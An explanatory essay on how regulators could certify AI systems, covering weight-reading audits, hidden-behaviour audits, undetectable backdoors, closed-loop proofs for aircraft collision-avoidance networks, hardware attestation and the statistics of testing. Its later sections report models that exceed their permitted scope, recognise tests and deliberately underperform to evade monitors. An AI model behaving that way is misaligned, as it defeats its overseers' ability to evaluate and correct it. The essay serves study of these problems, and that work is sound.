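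Verifying that a language model follows even a modest rule, such as "never gives unlawful advice", requires someone to define unlawful advice across all possible answers. Developers would probably train another model to recognise it. Even with faster verification tools, any proof would then hold only where that second model was right.

### Reading weights without a stated property

Interpretability could help where nobody can write the property down. If an investigator could describe what a network does from its weights, people could judge that description against the law, as they do with code. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, could tell what small networks were for by reading their weights.

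Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, showing Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of four networks that each played a different video game. Both models named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer, the success rate fell to chance, so the models were using the weights.

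The most impressive result concerned a network of 20,486 weights that plays the game Breakout. Without running the network, Astra and Opus 5.5 independently translated it into Python programs that an inspector could read. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tried.

But Astra had written this network weight by weight, from a strategy it had worked out in advance. Only 815 of the weights were not zero, whereas nearly all the weights in a trained network are in use. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own design, Astra could tell where objects were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. A manufacturer with a network like the Breakout one would do better to submit the program. The programs the models wrote for these games also scored higher than their networks.

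Wrong readings of weights can be hard to spot. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a test in which Opus 5.5 read the weights of small image networks without any tools. The model mistook a nearly perfect classifier of aerial images for one that recognised photographs of animals. It also gave the label "frog" to an output that depended on a feature responding mostly to trees.

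Running a network is a better way to find what it has learned than reading its weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. Some networks had a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose once a laboratory value passed a certain level, and others had none. Given only the printed weights, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights, but in only 4 of 6 on networks with 3,457. With a tool for doing calculations, it succeeded in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 attempts on networks with nothing planted.

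It did equally well when the tool returned only the network's predictions, not its weights. For networks like these, the right to run the system as often as necessary would therefore help an inspector more than a copy of its weights. The networks had at most 20 inputs, all named, which makes them much easier to explore than a network that receives images or text.

### False alarms

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained 32 models, including 8 neural networks, on records of real stroke patients and planted one flaw in each of 24. One flaw made a model underestimate the risk for a particular group. Astra did not know which models had flaws and could see only their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of those.

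It also reported many other problems. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check, although most of these described something real that was too small to count. Of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw, 21 still listed at least one problem. An authority that acted on these lists without checking them would reject nearly every model. It would first have to test each report against the model, which a program can do because the reports name specific inputs and effects.

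Liu and Yang wrote a script to look for the flaws. It found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. They knew what kinds of flaw to look for, but the instructions to Astra also named those kinds. The experiment therefore does not show how well a language model would find kinds of flaw that its instructions don't mention.

### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

Audits of large language models are harder because the behaviour may appear only in unusual conversations. In the usual experiment, researchers train a model to behave in some unwanted way and to deny it, and then ask an investigator to identify the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams succeeded.

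*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on a larger scale with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits when it could only chat with the model. The best additional tool, which had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. Other tools needed that access to examine or alter activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the strongest training against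 confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than by chatting alone, partly because it followed false leads when results were unclear.

Internal access did help with some behaviours. One group of models criticised AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics. But two tools that only wrote prompts reached 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use their tools better. Much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available, so a current audit would probably succeed more often.

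All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so these rates do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives partial evidence from an AI auditor that read answers from the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour. The model answered under instructions that did not let it deny having hidden goals. The auditor correctly found no hidden goal in only 49% of samples with one set of instructions and 53% with another. Most false alarms were about vague, harmless-sounding goals. The instructions made false alarms more likely, but an auditor who presses a model to confess in this way cannot treat a confession as proof.

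Authorities could also test a model for hidden behaviours by retraining some of its weights. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrains a small random share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it faster than one without it. The method distinguished five models with planted behaviours from matching models without them, after ten kinds of prompt had failed to do so. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified model they came from, although the researchers had chosen these seven because their behaviours were clear.

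Kane and colleagues then tried the method on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Retraining only 5% of its adjustable weights produced this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by retraining all of them. For two behaviours that the model was not known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. This comparison is useful to an authority that already has a complaint about a particular kind of conduct, but the method is little help without a suspicion to test. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

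Most of the evidence still comes from planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether success with these carries over to behaviours that arise naturally. Developers usually plant a behaviour with a short round of extra training, so it may leave clearer traces than a fault that developed over the whole of training.

### Planted behaviour that no audit can find

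Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could detect tampering from weights alone. In all 10 attempts, it picked out a small language model that someone had poisoned during training, and in 7 of 10 it picked out one poisoned by additional training afterwards. It never found the trigger for the bad behaviour or described the behaviour itself. An authority could treat such a result as a reason to investigate, but could not use it to tell the manufacturer what to correct.

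*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a behaviour in certain simple kinds of network that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The theorem concerns deliberate concealment and does not imply that audits will miss ordinary mistakes. But if a manufacturer bought its network from a supplier it has no reason to trust, an audit cannot guarantee that the network is free of planted behaviour.

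A proof of a specific property can still rule out planted violations of that property. If a sound tool proves that the truck's network obeys the warehouse rule for every input, no trigger hidden by the supplier can make the network break that rule. The inspector gets this protection only if the network is small enough to verify and somebody can write the rule in terms of the network's inputs.

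## Whether certified parts make a certified system

Even a proof that the truck's network always obeys the warehouse rule certifies only one part of the truck. The truck also has sensors, brakes and a computer that runs the network, and every speed the network sets changes its next inputs. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that only the whole system of machines, people and organisations can be safe, and that claims about a component mean little without a context of use. Some of the best evidence on this comes from neural networks that steer aircraft away from each other, because researchers have studied the same networks alone and in simulated flight.

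### Forty-five networks and five advisories

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it compares its own aircraft's position and speed with those of an approaching aircraft and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn), a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second. Engineers first calculated the best advisory for each situation and stored the answers in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks that imitate it and take up less than 3 megabytes.

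The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, the units that compute the weighted sums. The network receives five measurements: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. That advisory and the time left determine which network the system uses next.

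### Properties of a single decision

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used an early verification tool to check ten properties of these networks. Two were that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within certain ranges of distance and speed. Both held on all 42 networks tested. Another property, that a network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, held on the one network it applied to. The tool also found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining the network. Verification has since become much faster, and the best tools solved every problem on these aircraft networks in the 2026 competition.

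All ten properties concern one run of one network. A system could satisfy the first two at every step and still let the aircraft fly into the intruder. Suppose it switched every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn. It would never output "clear of conflict", but every two seconds the aircraft would be back on its old heading, having barely left its original line. To rule this out, someone has to analyse the closed loop, which is the network together with the aircraft's motion.

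### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed loop was safe. They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and worked backwards:

1. They added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. The first grid used steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a program can simply run the networks on each one that matters.
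2. The program divides the near-collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the vertical gap was closing.
3. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
4. It runs the networks on those earlier situations and keeps only the ones in which they would have issued the advisory that led to the near-collision.
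5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, going back one second each time. If no situations remain, that group of near-collisions cannot happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 kilometres), they are outside the system's range, where every encounter starts, and the program has found a path from a normal start to a near-collision.
6. It replays that path on the original system, without the added rounding. If the aircraft miss each other there, it makes the grid finer and searches again.

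Bak and Tran assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. Real flights break these assumptions, so a proof of safety based on them would be limited. But a near-collision under them is stronger evidence against the system, because a noisy sensor or a slow response can't have caused it.

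The program usually found a path to a near-collision in less than a minute, and replaying it on the original system also ended in a near-collision. In one case, a fast intruder came into range and the system ordered a turn at once, but its own aircraft was too slow to get away. In another, more troubling case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into it.

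A third near-collision took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before the aircraft came close, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the measured angle jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean that the intruder is directly behind, but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. An inspector could easily miss such a fault when checking the parts separately, because the code calculates the angle correctly and the network may behave well on either side of the jump.

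They did prove safety under narrower conditions, when the controlled aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 kilometres per hour), which is faster than airliners normally fly. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. They found another near-collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range.

Even within that range, the proof applies only to the version with the added rounding, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 feet per second are within 500 feet of each other for at most half a second, so they could pass that close between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

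Random simulation would have given a misleading picture of the danger. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, with no vertical separation, and found about 17 near-collisions per batch. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452.3 feet per second in these near-collisions, although the backward search had found one at 881.6. Another 150 million simulations, in which the vertical gap was closing, produced only about seven near-collisions in total.

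The study shows that the properties proved in 2017 were too weak to prevent collisions. These networks were an early prototype, so aircraft in service may not have these faults.

### Proofs that cover every later decision

A property of each decision can guarantee that the whole sequence is safe if engineers derive that property from the physics of the whole system. Suppose the truck chooses an action once a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. A useful property is that whenever the truck can still stop in time, its next action leaves it able to stop in time. A proof that it always brakes when a stationary obstacle is within 5 metres is not enough, because at 4 metres per second it needs 4² / 2 = 8 metres to stop.

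At 4 metres per second, the truck needs 8 metres to stop. If it is 13 metres from the obstacle, it may keep its speed for one second, which leaves 9 metres, but not for two, which would leave only 5. If the network leaves enough room to stop for every input, a truck that starts with enough room never hits a stationary obstacle, however long it runs.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general version of this method. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that specifies the permitted actions in each situation. An existing proof about the physics shows that the system stays safe for unlimited time if it follows this rule. A verification tool then checks that the network's action is always within the envelope. The tool examines only single decisions, and the proof extends the result to all later ones.

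They applied the method to networks from a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend, for encounters with an intruder in level flight. The networks were safe after two of the eight previous advisories they considered and unsafe after the other six. For one of those six, the tool found 49,428 separate regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the network reversed an earlier instruction to climb, and a near-collision occurred six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, the researchers found failures even after the two advisories for which the networks had been safe. They say the main obstacle to further case studies is a shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time.

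*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the same logic for a car on a straight highway, again without a time limit. But these methods only work if someone has already proved an envelope. Without one, a tool has to follow the loop forward step by step, and its errors can accumulate. If it overstated the range of possible positions by 10% at each step, the range would be about 300 times too wide after 60 steps.

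In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) reduce this problem by analysing all the steps as one large calculation, which preserves the connections between them. They report significant improvements over earlier tools, but their guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps. They also say the best existing tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and complex motion found in autonomous machines.

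Engineers can also store corrections for a network's known mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified versions of both aircraft systems. They ran each network on every point of a grid, compared its answers with the original table, and put the inputs it got wrong in a smaller table that the system checks first. In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of the points and the smaller table covered the rest.

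The combined system is correct at every grid point, but measurements in flight can fall between points. "Correct" also means only that the system matches the original table. If the table contains an advisory that leads to a collision, a perfect copy will contain it too, and finding it still requires closed-loop analysis.

### Exact numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs about networks treat every number as exact, but computers round. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits of a number, so above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) it cannot store every whole number. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give an example in which the order of a sum changes the result:

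(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In the first calculation, the computer cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, so it rounds the number down to 2⁵³ and loses the 1. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 1 remains. Exact arithmetic would give 1 in both cases.

A network computes many long sums, and processors working on parts of a sum in parallel may combine those parts in a different order each time. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order can give a different total. Current verifiers can therefore certify a network whose behaviour in deployment differs from what they proved.

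Rounding can break general properties as well as individual results. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some networks use between layers, never decreases as its input rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic. A proof that the truck never speeds up as a person gets closer could fail, at least slightly, for the same reason. The verification tool may also round its own calculations. Katz and colleagues used rounded calculations for speed and left a guarantee against the resulting errors to future work.

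For networks trained in the ordinary way, rounding errors often have little practical effect. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested robustness certificates for image networks, each meant to hold for changes up to a given size. For three ordinary networks, he found false certificates only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and none at the sizes normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. But a verifier that assumes exact numbers doesn't check the size of rounding errors, so it would not detect a network in which they were large.

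Murray's method accounts for rounding error in its proof. The usual check compares the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and a competing score, with the most that the margin could shrink. It calculates that limit by multiplying the permitted change in the image by the fastest rate at which the margin can change. If the margin is 0.50, the rate is 4 and the permitted change is 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most 0.40, so the label is safe. Murray also calculates the most that rounding could alter the scores for any image within the permitted change, and adds it to the 0.40. If rounding adds 0.05, the total is 0.45, which is below the margin, and the method certifies the label. If rounding adds 0.15, the total is 0.55, and the method does not certify the label because the total exceeds the margin.

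On five of six networks, this stricter check removed few certificates. On the sixth, which classifies small colour photographs, the share of test images with a certificate fell by 27.2 percentage points, although extra measurements before deployment recovered much of the loss. Each check took a few milliseconds on a laptop. Murray verified the theory with a proof checker but not the program that applies it. The method covers only a simple type of network and certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use for large language models. It also does not cover the special routines that some chips use to combine several operations.

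A manufacturer that controls its own hardware can instead use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small, equal steps, much as a shop counts money in cents. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the computer can hold. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the rounding error has a known maximum that a proof can account for. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to get proofs that hold in deployment.

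Fixed arithmetic is practical for a truck with one approved computer, but harder for a language model that runs on several kinds of processor. According to *TAO* (2025), software that forces results to be exactly reproducible runs slower and takes more engineering work. TAO instead accepts any result within a set tolerance for each operation. This check helps show that a company performed the calculation it claims, but a result within the tolerance can still fall on the wrong side of a safety limit.

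### Whether the approved weights are the ones running

A proof applies to a particular set of weights, so the inspector also needs to know that the truck is running those weights. A cryptographic hash, which is a short string that a program calculates from a file, helps with this. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one weight gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches. The inspector can record the hash when approving the truck and compare it with the hash of the installed file a year later.

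A dishonest operator could report the approved hash while running different weights. Attestation addresses this by having the processor produce the evidence. The software runs in an area of the hardware isolated from the rest of the computer. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The loaded software can then hash the weights and add that hash to the signed evidence. An authority therefore has to trust the manufacturer instead of the operator.

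A valid attestation proves which system is running but not how well it behaves, so even the truck that brakes only for distant obstacles could produce one every morning.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, combine attestation with runtime checks. They designed KNOX for regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where companies test AI systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. It runs AI agents in the protected areas of an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. For each request, it works as follows:

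1. A planning model reads the user's request, before the agent sees any outside material, and lists the expected actions in order. The system adds the permitted operations, the applicable privacy law and the conditions for stopping.
2. A second model carries out the task. Before each action, a separate program compares the action with this list and blocks anything that does not match.
3. The system records every action and verdict. Each record's hash also depends on the previous hash, so changing or removing one record changes the final hash.
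4. The hardware signs the final hash, and any authority can check the signature and the records.

Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three models and simulated tools such as email and shopping services. The checks for unexpected tool calls blocked every attempted deviation and allowed every legitimate call. All the checks combined added at most 0.42% to the time the agents took. That figure excludes the overhead of the protected hardware, which they estimate at under 7% based on earlier benchmarks.

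Compliance with privacy law was less certain, because another language model judged it. This judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three agents, but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures. The hardware can prove which judge reached a verdict, but wrong verdicts also get valid signatures.

KNOX's signed evidence also doesn't directly confirm that the operating system installed the filters chosen for each request, though Duddu and colleagues describe a way to add this. They exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and KNOX doesn't prevent an attacker from inferring secrets from the timing of its operations.

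### Behaviour that changes while the weights stay the same

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the operator's standing instructions, the tools it is connected to, and often passages that the system retrieves from a document collection for each question. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, give the example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness. Three weeks after its assessment, the operator rebuilds the document index, and the share of answers with invented information rises from 4% to 9%, although a hash of the weights would be the same before and after.

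Paul and Nandy say the change does not trigger a new assessment because it is not a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. That conclusion is too strong, because the definition does not mention weights, and an unforeseen change that makes the system fail the accuracy requirement can qualify. But the operator may not know the change had this effect until someone measures accuracy again.

Their remedy is to make certain changes trigger new tests automatically. The operator records hashes of the documents and instructions at assessment, and a program compares them with the current versions. It also checks for changes in the pattern of outputs and for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that a hash of the main file would not detect. The lowest tier of change triggers automated tests within 4 hours. The next tier also requires a person to review the risks within 48 hours,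 and evidence of a new capability requires a full reassessment.

A hash shows that a document has changed but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake and reversing the bank's lending policy both produce a new hash. If the documents change every day, the operator needs tests quick enough to run every day. An agent that reads web pages is even harder to certify, because pages that don't exist yet can't be hashed. KNOX deals with this by fixing the permitted actions before the agent reads anything from outside. This limits what a malicious page can make the agent do, but the agent may still repeat false information from the page in an answer.

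Connecting approved systems can also create a danger that none of them had alone. Suppose one agent can read patients' records but cannot send anything outside the hospital, while another can send email but cannot read the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but they can do so together if the first is allowed to pass text to the second. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. Its deliberately simple counterexample needs only an outcome that requires two capabilities at once.

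The paper concludes that validating components individually and then combining them gives no formal guarantee about the whole system. This is right when the checks ignore how the components interact. Teuber and colleagues' method avoids the problem because the property it checks in the network comes from a proof about the network and the aircraft together. For the hospital, the authority would have to approve the connection between the agents as well as the agents, and review that approval whenever the hospital connects another agent.

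## Whether a threshold passed in testing holds in use

If nobody can prove that a system obeys a rule, an authority can measure how often the system obeys it and approve the system if the rate is high enough. Article 9 of the EU AI Act takes this approach but lets the provider choose the certification thresholds. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that each jurisdiction set the thresholds for each field of use and allow only systems that pass to run there.

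Under this proposal, each planned use of a system gets five scores from 0 to 100.

| Score | What it measures | Duties under EU law that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Expected probability and severity of harm | Risk management, accuracy |
| Alignment | How far behaviour fits human goals, professional norms and regulation | Lawful intended purpose |
| Externality | Effects on third parties, such as discrimination | Non-discrimination, fundamental rights |
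| Control | Reliability of human override and shutdown | Human oversight |
| Auditability | Completeness and integrity of logs and data records | Data governance, record-keeping |

The scores come from standard test suites and a file of evidence, which includes the results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail, reports on the origin of the data, security statements and monitoring plans. A high Auditability score requires real logs, and claims about bias or robustness require evaluation reports. Saparning does not say which tests would produce the Alignment score.

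The authority approves the system only if every score reaches its own threshold, so high accuracy cannot make up for a missing emergency stop. In safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the threshold. A truck with a Control score of 92 and an interval from 87 to 97 would fail a threshold of 90.

Saparning defines Risk as expected harm, so a more dangerous truck should score higher. But the decision rule requires a score at or above the threshold, so read literally, it would approve dangerous trucks and reject safe ones. Externality has the same problem, and presumably both scales were meant to be reversed. Saparning also gives no formula for turning evidence into a score, so an authority could apply the rule exactly and still not know how often a truck that scores 92 hits someone.

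### What a clean test record allows

A failure rate is easier to interpret. Suppose the truck fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If a fleet of trucks makes a million decisions a day, that record is compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests alone cannot show it. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the same bound to about 4,700.

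Aviation has much stricter targets. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the target would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 1,000 aircraft flying day and night for about 340 years.

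Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

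They allow an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. A credit-scoring model comes close, since it can process years of stored applications in an afternoon. But the testers must also know the right answer to each case, and a bank's records do not show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

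### Starting with some confidence

Littlewood and Strigini also show that if an observer knows nothing else about a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for a further t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. To justify more optimism, an observer needs good reasons for confidence from before the test.

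Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes conservative Bayesian inference, a method that combines test results with an assessor's earlier confidence and can reduce the testing required to a feasible amount.

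Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that the truck misses at most 1 person in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it misses at most 1 in 1,000. The method takes the least favourable beliefs that fit this starting point, which are a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence is

0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

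This reaches 95% confidence after about 755 tests instead of 3,000. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs about 2,970, so weak initial confidence barely reduces the number of tests needed.

The initial 90% must be justified, for example by a proof, by the evidence about data and training that learning assurance requires, or by the manufacturer's record. If a development method has succeeded in all 10 earlier projects, another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives it an 11/12 chance, or 92%, of succeeding in the next similar one. But "success" here would mean that each earlier truck really missed at most 1 person in 100,000, and showing that by testing would have taken 300,000 tests per truck without a miss.

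Such reasoning can go wrong in other ways. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that Bayesian assessments of driverless cars can be dangerously optimistic if the driving data lack detail. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, even without dishonesty. IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

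### When use stops resembling the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use and that they are independent. If 3,000 video frames come from one morning in which the truck met 30 people, the inspector has closer to 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

A system that passed a threshold in testing can fail it in use because conditions change. Suppose the truck's network misses 1% of kneeling workers and nobody else. If 1% of the people in the tests were kneeling, the overall miss rate was 0.01%, well within a threshold of 0.1%. The warehouse then moves its stock to lower shelves, so that 20% of the people the truck meets are kneeling. The miss rate rises to 0.2%, and the truck fails the threshold even though its weights haven't changed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that, even for ordinary programs, nobody knows how to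 convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

Rare situations may be missing from the tests. If a situation arises once in 10,000 encounters, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests contain no example of it. A fleet with a million encounters a day would meet it about 100 times daily.

A manufacturer can also train a system specifically to score well. Saparning addresses this by proposing several separate scores, documentary evidence for each, and thresholds that regulators can raise when they notice gaming. Separate scores help, but raising a threshold does little if the score no longer measures the danger.

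Even an honest manufacturer can pass by submitting enough versions. A truck that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If the manufacturer submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, even if each version faces new tests. To lower that chance to 5%, the authority would have to require about 6,000 tests without a failure for each version. The authority therefore needs to know how many versions failed before one passed.

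### Models that recognise a test

A language model can also respond to signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Even zero failures in 100 independent runs would be consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

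Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a test in which researchers left a tempting shortcut in the test software. Astra never tried to use it, but in half of the runs its written reasoning dealt with how it would be graded. That reasoning makes the clean result weaker evidence about situations with no sign of a grader, though it does not prove that Astra would take the shortcut in them.

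A model's written reasoning shows only some of the cases in which it recognises a test. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic also looked for signs of test recognition in the model's activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its findings, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of single conversation turns, 6.5% had signs only in the activations, and about 1% had them in the text. Anthropic considered these rates low enough, together with other evidence, for a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

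An inspector could try to correct for this by ignoring the tests that the model recognised. If that removes 29% of 3,000 clean tests, 2,130 remain and the upper bound rises from 0.10% to 0.14%. But the model is unlikely to recognise all kinds of test equally often. Tests of the worst behaviour tend to need the most contrived situations, so the correction may remove the tests that matter most.

Digital Applied (2026), reviewing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports similar signs in about 24% of training episodes in coding tasks where cheating the grader was a high risk. They affected how the models presented their work but not the code itself.

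When a model needs a low score to be approved, as in a test of whether it can help with cyberattacks, it may score below its real ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

### Confidence cut-offs

Engineers can also set an action threshold, which lets the system act only when its confidence is high. The truck might drive at full speed past an object only if the network is more than 0.95 confident that the object is a pallet. A reviewer can find the 0.95 in the code, but the confidence compared with it comes from the network's weights.

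An image network typically calculates a raw score for each label, and the inference code converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With raw scores a for "pallet" and b for "person", the confidence in "pallet" is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is about 2.718. For raw scores of 2 and 0, this gives 0.88, so the truck slows down. If further training doubled the weights and constants in the last layer, the raw scores for the same image would be 4 and 0, and the confidence would be 0.98. The truck would now drive past at full speed, although the network ranks the two labels exactly as before and knows nothing more about the object.

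Engineers can check the network's confidence against labelled images that were not used in training. If the network is right on only 870 of 1,000 images where its confidence was about 0.95, they can rescale its outputs until its confidence matches its accuracy. After this calibration, 0.95 is a fair estimate for images like those. A worker under a grey tarpaulin may be unlike any of them, and the estimate may not hold there, because the scores for "pallet" and "person" must still add up to 1.

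### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For the truck, a common version works as follows:

1. Engineers take 99 labelled images that played no part in training. For each one, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct label.
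2. They sort the 99 error scores and take the 95th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new image, the program keeps every label whose error score would be at most 0.80, which means every label with a confidence of at least 0.20.
4. If the confidence is 0.75 for "pallet" and 0.25 for "person", both labels stay in the set, and the truck slows down because "person" is among them.

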